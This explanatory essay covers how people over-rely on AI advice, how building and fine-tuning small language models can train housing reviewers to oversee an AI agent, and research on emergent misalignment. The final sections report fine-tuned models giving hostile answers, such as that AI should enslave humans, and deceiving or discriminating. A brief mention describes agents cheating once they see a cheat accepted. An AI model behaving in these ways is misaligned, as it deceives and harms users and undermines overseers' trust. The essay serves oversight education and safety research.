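Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested paragraphs of this kind on 308 Americans. The participants answered difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting detail, links to sources, both or neither. The last column averages the results for Theta's right and wrong answers.

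| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed so often with wrong answers partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. Even so, the table shows that an explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta whether or not it was right. Sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, although they clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time.

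Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, people said they would ask one 65% of the time if it gave only its answer, and 28% of the time if it also gave an explanation. A housing reviewer who reads a full set of reasons may likewise feel there is nothing left to ask.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People relied on these three answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. An overseer can't count on such contradictions, though, because a model can be wrong and still be consistent.

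Explanations can also be worse than nothing if they misrepresent how the system reached its answer. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, studied a system that recognises activities in videos and found that people who saw inaccurate explanations performed worse than people who saw none.

Other additions to an answer mostly make people more cautious. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered logic questions and estimated how many beans were in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Some saw a reminder to verify the advice, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and some got advice that left them to work out the answer. These measures reduced over-reliance, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice too. Only the reminder improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions.

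Most of this evidence comes from questions with one right answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that research on over-reliance has mainly used multiple-choice decisions. A housing draft is longer and can be partly right, so a reviewer has more to check and more reasons to stop early.

### Looking for reasons to agree

Reviewers might do better with plenty of time to check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people that time in *Confirmation bias*, a study in scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

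Researchers paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to answer 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers gave a first guess, read a reasoned answer from GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right 75% of the time.

After about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers averaged 74%, which they would have matched by accepting every answer. Half of them also had a list of points to research, written by GPT-4 itself, and did no better, at 73%.

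More worryingly, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues put this down to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so someone who looks up three of them and finds them correct may feel surer of the conclusion without having checked the part that is wrong.

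The experiment doesn't show whether confirmation bias was the cause. On hard questions, online research may mislead even people who have never seen an AI's answer. Ten people did the same task without GPT-4 and averaged 73%, about the same as the other participants. Two of the ten beat all 106 freelancers and two others did worse than nearly all the freelancers, so we can't conclude much from such a small and varied group.

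Another of their experiments suggests a partial remedy. Of 192 people who discussed difficult questions with an older model, half first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments weren't significantly more accurate overall, but they were more accurate when the model was wrong. The second finding came from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, so it needs repeating. If it holds, the housing agent could write the best case for the opposite decision next to each draft. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the draft may not be enough, because participants in both experiments had guessed before they saw the AI's answer. But those guesses were little better than chance, and a housing reviewer's first view would be more reliable.

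All these people knew that the AI made mistakes. What they lacked was any idea of which answers to doubt.

### Showing where the system fails

A tutorial of selected successes and failures can supply that. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2021) tested something similar with an AI that answers questions about pictures. In each round, people saw a picture, a question and the AI's answer. Most groups then saw two more examples. Everyone then saw a new picture and predicted whether the AI would answer the same question about it correctly.

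Depending on their group, people saw random pictures and questions, real pictures for which the same question had a different answer, or two edited copies of the original picture. The researchers had erased an area that mattered for the question from one copy and an area that didn't from the other. They chose these areas using either records of where people look when answering the question or the AI's attention, meaning how much weight it gave to each part of the picture.

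| Examples shown | Failures predicted | Successes predicted | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| Random pictures and questions | 46.3% | 78.3% | 62.3% |
| Edited, using people's attention | 54.5% | 73.1% | 63.8% |
| Edited, using the AI's attention | 42.8% | 77.2% | 60.0% |
| Other real pictures | 43.8% | 85.9% | 64.9% |

Someone who always predicted success would average 50%. By that standard every group had learned something, and the people who saw other real pictures did best. But they predicted slightly fewer failures than people who saw no examples, and their whole advantage came from recognising successes. The comparison is rough, because they faced fewer failures than the other groups (36% of cases instead of about 47%). An overseer would be better off with the pictures edited using people's attention, because the people who saw those predicted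 more failures and raised fewer false alarms than people who saw no examples.

Edited pictures may work well because they change only one thing. When Alipour and colleagues erased the racket from a picture of a tennis match, the AI identified the sport as baseball. This shows viewers that the AI had been relying heavily on the racket. The housing office could do the same by removing only the rental contract from an old application and showing reviewers what the agent does with each version.

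People may also learn more from seeing what a system does than from explanations of why it does it. In 2018, Arjun Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that explanations didn't help people predict a similar system's answers or failures, but familiarity with its behaviour did.

In Alipour and colleagues' experiment, the examples usually concerned the same question as the test, so people could succeed by learning whether the AI can recognise sports, without learning where it fails in general. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tried to teach the more general skill. Their method searches for groups of similar cases in which people rely on an AI too much or too little, and uses a language model to describe each group in plain words. People then learn these descriptions as rules before they start work. A rule for the housing office might be "Check the income yourself if the applicant is paid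 weekly." In experiments on spotting objects in pictures and answering questions, the researchers found that this training could make people more accurate when working with an AI.

Similarly, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes giving the public plain reports of how a model is likely to behave. These would help correct the error that Vafa and colleagues measured, in which people who saw a model answer one question correctly expected it to get too many others right.

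A weakness of rules like these is that someone has to find the failures first. The office would need a large set of past drafts with known mistakes, and memorising the rules would leave a reviewer no better prepared for a failure outside that set.

### The condition to beat

The strongest explanation-only training would therefore be a tutorial on the housing agent itself. It would pair similar applications that the agent handles differently, and give a rule for each area where the agent is known to fail. Reviewers could predict the agent's decision on each example before being shown it, since this doesn't require access to a model. A general lesson on how AI works would be a much weaker comparison, so doing better than it would be little evidence for hands-on training.

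Even with the most helpful examples in Alipour and colleagues' experiment, people could not predict almost half of the AI's failures.

Building may well do no better than a tutorial when reviewers already use the agent. Spending a week training a small model won't show them that this particular agent misreads weekly wages, but they can learn that from a tutorial. Building has a better chance when the agent changes, because the tutorial's rules then go out of date and reviewers have to work out for themselves where the new version is likely to fail.

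## Building a small language model from scratch

To work out where a new version of the agent is likely to fail, reviewers need some idea of how a language model turns examples into output. The simplest language model fits on a sheet of paper. A learner can start there and then build a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Much of the learning in exercises like this seems to come from wrong predictions, so the learner should write down what they expect before each run.

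### Counting letters

The paper model predicts the next character from the current one. To build it, the learner takes a short text, here "the tenant sent the rent", and counts how often each character follows another. Spaces count as characters, and the text ends with a space.

| Current character | What follows it in the text | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| t | space 3 times, h twice, e once | 50%, 33%, 17% |
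| e | n 3 times, space twice | 60%, 40% |
| space | t twice, s once, r once | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| n | t 3 times, a once | 75%, 25% |
| h | e twice | 100% |
| s | e once | 100% |
| r | e once | 100% |
| a | n once | 100% |

This table is the whole model. To generate text, the learner starts from a space and picks the next character at random, using the probabilities in the row for a space. After a t, for example, they can roll a die and write a space on a 1, 2 or 3, an h on a 4 or 5, and an e on a 6. Then they go to the row for the new character and roll again. One series of rolls gives "thent se renant".

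Every pair of neighbouring characters in that output occurs in the original text, but none of the three words does. The learner could have thrown away the text before the first roll and still produced this output, so the model can't have looked the words up. Seeing this is useful for anyone who believes that a chatbot finds its answers in a database.

*LLMs Unplugged* (2025), a teaching resource by Ben Swift of the Australian National University, does the same with pairs of words. Learners tally the pairs on a paper grid and generate new text with dice. Swift has tried it with school students, technology professionals and public servants, so it would probably suit a housing office. The resource tells learners that language models predict the next word by counting patterns, which is true only of the paper models. A reviewer who stopped here might no longer think that a model consults a database,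 but wrongly believe that it consults a tally sheet instead.

### Measuring the errors

Reading the output gives only a rough idea of how good a model is. Cross-entropy loss gives a number. It is the usual loss for language models, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right character, averaged over a whole text:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

For the word "rent" and the space that follows it, the table gives r a probability of 0.25 after a space, then e 1, n 0.6, t 0.75 and the final space 0.5. The losses are 1.39, 0, 0.51, 0.29 and 0.69, which average 0.58. The average over the whole text is 0.66. A model that gave all eight characters equal probability would average ln 8, or 2.08.

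The model gives the word "rat" a probability of zero because "a" never follows "r" in the training text, so its loss on that word is infinite. People who work with counting models avoid this by adding a small amount to every count, but a low loss on the training text is still weak evidence of how well a model will do on other text. Builders therefore hold some text back from training and measure the loss on that as well, for much the same reason that a test of an overseer's predictions needs new files.

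### What a transformer adds

The paper model produced "renant" because it predicts each character from only the one before it, so at the second n the earlier letters have no effect on what comes next. Using more of the preceding characters would help, but the table soon becomes impractically large. With 26 letters and a space, a table of pairs has 729 cells. Predicting from the last two characters takes 19,683 cells, and predicting from the last five takes about 387 million, nearly all of them empty because most combinations never occur.

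A transformer replaces the table of counts with weights that it uses for every combination of characters. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* explains a complete transformer in 200 lines of Python and suggests building it in stages. The learner starts with a table of counts, replaces it with a small neural network, automates the calculation of gradients, and then adds attention, which draws on earlier characters. The finished program has 4,192 weights and learns from about 32,000 first names.

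Each character enters the network as a list of 16 numbers, which training adjusts along with everything else. From the list at each position, the network computes three more, called the query, the key and the value. To get a score for an earlier position, it multiplies the current query by that position's key, number by number, and adds up the products. A function called softmax then turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1:

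proportion = e^score ÷ the sum of e^score over all positions

Suppose the network has reached the second m in "emma" and has to predict what comes next. Say the scores are 2 for the e and 0 for each m (leaving out the marker that opens each name). Exponentiating the scores gives about 7.4 for the e and 1 for each m, so the e gets 7.4 ÷ 9.4, or 79%, of the weight and each m gets 11%. The network mixes the letters' values in these proportions, so most of the result comes from the e. Karpathy suggests that training might produce a pattern like this, without anyone writing a rule about vowels, because recent vowels help to predict the next letter.

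More weights process the mixture, and the last layer gives a score to each of the 27 possible next characters, counting the end of the name as one. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities too. Before training, the loss is about 3.3, or ln 27, which is the loss from giving every character equal probability. After 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on Karpathy's laptop, the loss is around 2.37. The model is then about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 11 characters. It produces made-up names such as "karia" and "vialan", along with a few real ones such as "anna".

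### From noise to near-sentences

Longer texts make the change easier to see. *nanoGPT*, an earlier program by Karpathy, comes with instructions for training on Shakespeare one character at a time. The text contains 65 different characters, according to *Model Card — shakespeare-nanogpt-1 (v1)*, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of ln 65, or 4.17. The last two rows below show two separate models, each trained for about three minutes. The third column is e to the power of minus the loss, which is a kind of average of the probabilities the model gave to the right characters.

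| Model | Loss | Average probability | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.17 | 1.5% | Random characters |
| Small, on an ordinary processor | 1.88 | 15% | "Whell's the couse, the came light gacks" |
| Larger, on a powerful graphics chip | 1.47 | 23% | "And cowards it be strawn to my bed" |

A model learns the layout of a play before it learns to make sense. Even the weaker model opened a speech with "GLEORKEN VINGHARD III:", in capitals and with a colon, as a speaker's name should be. The stronger one uses real characters' names and mostly real words, but still writes nonsense, such as Duke Vincentio's line "I thank your eyes against it." Layout recurs on every page, so the training text contains many examples of it, while sense depends on rarer and longer patterns.

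Watching a small model master the form of a play while still writing nonsense is worth an overseer's time. A caseworker who writes a decision with the right headings, tone and paragraph numbers probably knows the rules as well, but a housing reviewer who has watched such a model has a reason not to assume the same of an AI agent's drafts.

### Three changes to try

Once the small model works, the learner can start to damage it, most easily by cutting the training data. If only a few pages of Shakespeare are left, the model produces garbled text or, if it trains for long enough, reproduces the pages. Given an opening unlike anything in those pages, it still continues, with no sign that anything is missing, because a transformer multiplies any input by its weights and always produces probabilities for the next character. A counting model with a long context stops instead, as someone who thinks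 of a model as a database would expect, because it has no row for a combination that was not in its training text. This difference is a good reason not to end the exercise with the paper model.

Training a model on biased data should correct the belief that a model's output is prejudiced only if a programmer made it so. The learner could write 1,000 one-line housing decisions in which 90% of the applications without a contract end in "refused". A model that learns them well will give "refused" a probability of about 0.9 after "no contract", although nobody wrote that rule. MIT Solve describes a children's version, in which adding more yellow to the input makes yellow more likely in the output. In one of the Australian workshops, people built models from a poem in English and in Luritja, an Aboriginal language. Swift points out that a model trained on Luritja produces Luritja.

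The output can even be more lopsided than the data. Most text generators divide the scores by a temperature setting before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5, which Karpathy uses to generate his names, has the same effect as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. The 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01 before rescaling, so "refused" comes out about 99% of the time. A learner who predicted 90% will have to work out what caused the difference.

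At first, longer training lowers the loss on both the training text and the text the learner held back. If training continues on a small text, the training loss keeps falling but the held-back loss starts to rise, because the network is learning the peculiarities of that text, including its misprints. This is called overfitting, and seeing it corrects the belief that more training is always better, provided that the learner looks at both losses, since the training loss alone would show only improvement.

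The same exercise can correct a related mistake, the belief that AI keeps learning as people use it. Once training stops, the learner can generate a thousand names without changing any of the model's weights. A housing reviewer who has corrected the same error 50 times may wrongly assume that the agent is learning from the corrections. It will do so only if the supplier trains it on them or the system stores them somewhere the agent can read.

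No published experiment appears to have tested these changes one at a time to see which beliefs each one shifts. The pairings of changes with beliefs are therefore informed guesses, and a trainer should check them by asking learners what they expect before each change.

### Choosing a tool

*Little Language Models*, by Dhariwal and Dhariwal, describes the easiest way to start after pen and paper. Their program, from the MIT Media Lab, aims to teach "probabilistic thinking" to children aged 8 to 16. Children put their own options on digital dice and later use blocks that learn the probabilities from data, much as the paper model does. They also learn about context length, or how much earlier text a model takes into account, according to EU Code Week's *Little Language Models*. Children learn the concepts by building and seeing them rather than through lectures, according to Mulligan's *Kids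 are learning how to make their own little language models*. The program doesn't include a transformer, though, so an adult would outgrow it quickly. People who would rather not build anything could play one of two games proposed in *Using Games to Learn How Large Language Models Work* (Chen and Pu, 2026).

*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) describes the Little Language Machine, which is probably the most suitable tool for housing reviewers. It trains a real transformer in a web browser, so learners don't have to install anything or write code. The smallest version has 2 million weights and fits in 0.24 gigabytes of memory, and another has 4 million weights. Learners pick a ready-made text, such as Shakespeare or children's stories, or supply their own, and an indicator shows whether it is large enough for the chosen model. They can watch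 the loss as the model trains and generate text from it at any point. Readable text usually appears within minutes. No data leaves the computer, which would matter to an office that wanted to use its own files.

Reviewers who can program have more choice. Every step is visible in Karpathy's 200 lines, and *Microgpt is a GPT you can visualize in the browser* describes a version that displays the numbers passing through the network. nanoGPT trains larger models but covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. Its successor, *nanochat*, adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training on scored answers) and a chat window. When it came out in October 2025, matching GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, took about 12 hours on rented machines at $24 an hour, according to Willison (2025), in *nanochat*. By March 2026 it took two hours and cost $48. OpenAI's training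 run for GPT-2 had cost about $43,000.

Karpathy suggests asking the finished chatbot why the sky is blue, and then why it is green. The second question is a good prediction exercise because a reviewer has to decide beforehand whether the model will reject the false premise.

### Before and after a week with the Little Language Machine

Pope and Tedre tried their tool in a compulsory first-year computing course at a Finnish university, before the course had covered machine learning. The students first answered written questions about how and why language models sometimes produce text that is wrong, implausible or nonsensical. For homework, they chose data, trained and fine-tuned small models, watched the output change and wrote short reflections. Then they answered the same questions. The sequence took a week, and 162 students completed it.

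The share of respondents who blamed the training data for a model's errors rose from 13% before the homework to 38% afterwards. Mentions of misconceptions, such as that a web search had failed or that the model had translated badly from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. Pope and Tedre's significance test wrongly treats the two sets of answers as coming from different people, but the rise in answers blaming the data is too large to be chance under the correct test as well.

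The cause of the rise is much less clear. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after a week of reading about language models, or after no lesson. Answering the same question twice may also have shown students what sort of answer was expected. The students had also just written reflections on how their models changed, so some of the benefit may have come from explaining things, which can help even without building a model.

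The result also covers only explanations, since no student had to predict which questions a model would get wrong. The 27 misconceptions that students lost may not all have been mistakes, because many chatbots do search the web. The Little Language Machine doesn't, so the students may have learned a fact about this model and applied it to all chatbots.

At the end, 62% of students still didn't mention training data. Pope and Tedre accept that a brief exercise leaves people far from having an expert's mental model.

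### What teenagers made of their models

Written answers to two questions can't show how people reason while they build. Morales-Navarro, Noh and Kafai (2025) observed this more closely in a five-day workshop they ran for 35 ninth-graders, who designed small models using nanoGPT. *Building babyGPTs* describes one team of three in detail.

The team wanted a model that would write Marvel film scripts. They argued about which films to include, pasted scripts into a file and counted the tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes. The first *Iron Man* script had 30,000 tokens and the second only 15,000, so they kept adding films until they reached 80,050. The school's computers blocked the software, so a researcher trained the models overnight, one for 200 steps and one for 2,400.

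The next morning the three read the results aloud and laughed. One line, "I'm gonna stop you", could have come from a real film, but soon afterwards a character "was a radiation". A boy who called himself Optimus complained that nobody could tell who was speaking and that the story had no direction. He said it sounded like "someone drunk trying to write this". *High School Students as Designers of Generative Language Models*, a later summary of the case, concludes that the team came to understand how the training process and the quality and quantity of data affect the output.

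That seems fair, but it is based on one team, chosen because its records were the most complete, and nobody tested what its members knew before or after. The team's prompts included "Make Captain America evil" and "Let Thanos win", which are orders, although the model had only learned to continue scripts. A teacher had explained that prompts were seeds for new text. The paper doesn't mention whether the students were surprised that the model didn't obey. A trainer could draw much more attention to this, because people who have used only finished chatbots have no reason to suspect that following instructions takes extra training.

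Morales-Navarro, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Building to Understand*, studied a second workshop with 16 teenagers, aged 14 and 15, who already attended a science programme. The teenagers met for four short sessions in the spring, then for four hours a day over a week. They acted out an artificial neuron, with different people playing the inputs and weights, and compared nine models trained on scripts from the sitcom *Friends*, with three lengths of training and three temperatures. Then they designed their own data sets, chose the settings, studied the results and revised the data for a second round. The researchers again trained the models overnight.

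One team of teenagers trained a recipe generator on only 22,794 tokens. Its recipe listed a cup of milk three times, and the directions soon broke down into fragments of words. Another team used nearly ten times as much text, taken from *Transformers* scripts. Their model put characters' names and lines in the right places, but the conversation made no sense. Recipes and scripts are too different for a fair comparison, but the script model looks similar to the Shakespeare models, which learned form before meaning.

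The researchers listed ten technical ideas that the teenagers expressed in recordings of the last three days. Several were correct. The teenagers said that people design data sets, that the quality of the data affects the output, and that training adjusts weights. One boy described a neuron as "inputs times weights plus bias". Others understood that temperature controls randomness, and some understood that a model predicts a probable next token.

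But some said that a model gives the most common or average answer, and some still thought that it searches a database, including two teenagers who had helped to design a model that could not search. One, with the pseudonym Meow Meow, said that output depended on the probability of tokens, but also that models "search data and then it gives you the output". The other, Darwin, thought that the AI starts by searching, then thinks, then finds the most efficient answer.

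Morales-Navarro and colleagues see these ideas as pieces of knowledge that learners can refine, in line with diSessa's view. The idea that a model gives the most common answer could grow into an understanding of probability. The idea that it searches the data is harder to build on, because it leads to the wrong expectation about missing facts. Chi would probably say that the teenagers had added new vocabulary to an old category. The study can't settle this because it recorded which ideas came up, but not how often, and didn't compare them with earlier ones. *Investigating Youth's Technical and Ethical Understanding of Generative Language Models* (Morales-Navarro, 2025), a plan for the research, proposed interviewing participants before and after, which would show whether ideas such as searching became less common.

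The researchers thought that comparing outputs was especially productive, and that the teenagers spoke most clearly about data, training and temperature while revising and comparing. This fits the earlier evidence for prediction and checking. It also suggests a quicker alternative to building models, since the *Friends* models were ready-made. A reviewer could compare nine finished models in an hour and might learn much of what these teenagers learned in a week.

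### Is "too little data" a good explanation?

After training their own models, many of Pope and Tedre's students wrote that errors occur because the data set is too small or the training too short. That explanation is often right for a model with 2 million weights trained on a few plays. But the students may also have picked it up from the tool, which has an indicator that warns users when their text is too small.

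The explanation is partly right for frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence. Karpathy lists more data, longer training and a larger model as ways to get better names, and says the same settings matter at full scale. But frontier models learn from trillions of tokens, so a general shortage of text is unlikely to be why one gets a wage slip wrong.

Models also fail for reasons other than a lack of data. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) examined small models trained to solve computer-generated school maths problems. Many of their mistakes were systematic. The model's internal numbers represented a quantity as needed or ready to calculate when it wasn't, and the researchers could detect some of these mistakes before the model had written the first step. They noticed similar unnecessary steps in GPT-4. The cheating agents in Vaid's experiments didn't lack data either,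 since a line in the record showing that the system had accepted a cheat was enough to change their behaviour.

Sometimes more data would make the problem worse. If the housing agent learned from the office's past decisions to refuse applications without a contract, another 10,000 such decisions would teach it to refuse them more reliably. A reviewer who blamed a shortage of data would be asking the supplier for more of the data that caused the problem.

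"Too little data" can explain any error after it has happened, so on its own it predicts none. It becomes a good working hypothesis when the reviewer specifies what kind of data was scarce. If few past applicants lived on houseboats, for example, the agent may do badly on applicants who do, and the reviewer can check those files. As a general answer, "too little data" is better than blaming a web search that never took place, but it could easily become a new misconception, and people are often drawn to a single outside cause.

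Before the learner moves on from the paper model to the transformer, a trainer can ask what would happen if the table were built from all of Shakespeare instead of five words. Many learners will predict proper sentences. The probabilities do become more accurate, and the loss on new text falls for a while before levelling off, but the output is still gibberish because the model predicts each character from only the one before it.

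## Fine-tuning a model and watching it change

The housing office will probably rely on its supplier to fine-tune an existing language model rather than train one from scratch. The reviewers will then have to judge an agent that no longer behaves quite as they remember. They can practise on a small model that already answers questions, by asking it the same questions before and after fine-tuning and comparing the answers.

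### The exercise

1. Choose a small open model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. It should already follow instructions.
2. Write a fixed list of test questions. Some should resemble the training examples and others should have nothing to do with them. Ask each question several times, since the answers vary, and record them all.
3. Write down how the answers to each group of questions will change, and why.
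4. Fine-tune the model on a narrow set of examples, such as 1,000 housing decisions.
5. Ask the same questions again. Compare the new answers with the old ones and with the predictions, and look for the cause of each wrong prediction.

A common fine-tuning method called LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used it to train models on 5,400 examples in 43 updates, and saved a copy of each model every five updates. A learner can use copies like these to see when a model's behaviour changed.

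The learner also needs a control, because fine-tuning on almost anything can alter a model's tone or make it worse at other tasks. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used 12 sets of questions. For each set, they trained one copy of each model on bad answers and a second copy on good answers to the same questions. If only the first copy starts to misbehave, the bad answers are the likely cause.

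### A model that learns the wrong clue

Suppose the learner wants a model to decide applications mainly on income, and collects 100 refusals and 100 approvals as examples. Income doesn't settle every case, because some applicants above the income limit have an exemption and some below it fail for another reason. Most of the refusals come from old paper files and are marked "scanned", and most of the approvals come from the newer web system and are marked "online".

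| In the file | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Income above the limit | 80 | 20 |
| Income below the limit | 20 | 80 |
| Marked "scanned" | 95 | 5 |
| Marked "online" | 5 | 95 |

A model that used only income could get 80% of these files right, with an average loss of 0.50, while one that used only the mark could get 95% right, with an average loss of 0.20. Since training lowers the loss, it will push the model towards using the mark.

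We can work out what happens when the two clues conflict with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that multiplies together the evidence from each clue. It adds one to every count so that no combination is impossible. For a scanned application from someone below the income limit, the odds of refusal are:

(21 ÷ 81) × (96 ÷ 6) = 4.1

That is an 81% probability of refusal for someone whose income is low enough. A fine-tuned language model doesn't do this sum, but training it to reduce its loss pushes it towards the mark for the same reason.

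If the learner tests the classifier on more files from the same two sources, it will get about 95% right and look excellent. But if the office then stops taking paper applications, every new file will be marked "online", and the classifier will approve them all, including those from people far above the limit.

The learner can find the fault by changing "scanned" to "online" in one file and running the classifier again. If the decision changes, the mark was responsible. To repair the classifier, they can collect new examples in which half the refusals and half the approvals are scanned. After training on these, the classifier goes back to using income, because the mark no longer helps predict the decision. But its accuracy on files like the original training examples falls from 95% to 80%, so someone who judged by accuracy alone would conclude that the repair had made it worse.

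Training rewards whatever fits the examples. The learner wanted the model to decide based on income, but that intention affects the result only as far as the examples express it. A reviewer who has made this mistake has good reason to ask where a supplier's examples came from.

People who know their subject very well make the same mistake. In *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) worked with a professional cellist who was training classifiers to recognise her bowing from sensors on the bow. She could check a classifier by playing and watching its output, or by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some examples and tests a model trained on the rest.

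She trained at least three versions of a classifier for each of six tasks. On four of those tasks, she tended to give lower ratings to the versions that did better in cross-validation. In one, she had mislabelled a whole category. In the other three, she had probably varied something else along with the bowing, such as which string she played, and the classifier had learned that instead. Cross-validation couldn't reveal this because the held-back examples had the same flaw. She discovered the problems by playing, and eventually rated her classifiers for all four tasks 10 out of 10.

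### Narrow training, broad change

The model in the housing example learned the wrong rule for its intended task. Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the training examples never mention. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, with no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no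 misaligned answers.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. So the flawed code can't be the whole cause, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples also matters.

The 20% figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original researchers selected those eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. A learner who picks the test questions after seeing the answers could easily exaggerate a change in the same way.

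### Repeating it on a small model

Insecure code is a poor choice of training data for a classroom. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on it, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Harmful advice seems to work better. Betley and colleagues report that Edward Turner and others trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Turner's team found the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights.

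The tests by Domingues and colleagues are a good template for the exercise. They trained eight open models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. Their score shows how much of the available room for getting worse a model has used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

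If a model deceives people in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, the shift is the increase of 0.4 divided by the largest possible increase, 0.8, which gives 0.5. The average shift was 0.22 for Gemma-3-4B (4 billion weights) and 0.24 for Qwen3-8B (8 billion), while the shifts for the controls stayed close to zero. Small models can therefore show the effect. However, Qwen3-8B also gave far fewer coherent answers after training, so learners should be careful not to count incoherent answers as malicious.

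Size explained little of the difference between models. One with 14 billion weights had the largest shift, 0.57, and one with 27 billion hardly changed. Schreiber and Goldstein, however, found that larger models were more susceptible, both with insecure code and with medical data. The two results may differ because of the training data or the tests. Chance may also have played a part, because Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset.

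A learner should also ask the model more than one kind of question. On average, the models trained on insecure code scored zero on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but they shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. Anyone who used only the eight questions would have concluded that the models had not changed.

A learner could use the saved copies to investigate a disagreement about when misalignment appears during fine-tuning. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average before they became misaligned, so stopping early would usually have avoided the problem. But Betley and colleagues saw misalignment grow in a model with 32 billion weights while it was still getting better at the task, and concluded that stopping early wasn't a simple remedy.

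### Why it spreads

One explanation is that a model has internal features for something like a malicious character, and that bad examples on any subject strengthen them. Betley and colleagues cite research that found a "toxic persona" feature. In that research, training on insecure code strengthened the feature, and unrelated questions then activated it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think this gives the model too much of a personality. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded the activations that training examples and test questions produced in it, and measured how far each question was from the average training example. After fine-tuning, the closer questions tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Changing the format of the examples, by rewriting medical advice as code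 or insecure code as advice, changed their content very little but reduced misaligned answers by about half on average.

They also told models directly to act evil and found no consistent link between distance and harmful answers. But the link was strong in one of the four models, so this is weaker evidence against the persona explanation than the average suggests. A persona could also be easier to activate with questions that resemble the training data.

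A third explanation concerns what the model already represents as true. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on incorrect answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, none of them harmful in themselves. After training on mildly wrong maths answers, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. The trained model gave false answers when it had to write them in its own words, but still assigned the true answers a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

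The maths answers that were most wrong were also nonsensical, so disbelief may not have been the cause. In a second experiment, which dealt with this problem better, the researchers taught the model 12 false facts, one at a time, in two ways. Some examples simply asserted the false fact, while others described a coherent world in which it was true. The second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and a probe suggested that the model had accepted those facts more fully.

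The last two explanations could both be right, because distance helps to predict which questions will get bad answers after training, while disbelief helps to predict which training data will cause them. But disbelief can't easily explain why Betley and colleagues also caused misalignment with lists of numbers, which make no claims that a model could disbelieve.

If disbelief does matter, an ordinary update could cause problems. Suppose the income limit rises and the supplier fine-tunes the housing agent to state the new figure, but the model still represents the old one as correct. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues warn about updates like this, though the claims they trained the model to make were false and contradicted what it knew, and a true update may be less harmful. The reviewers should ask the agent questions unrelated to income as well as questions about the limit.

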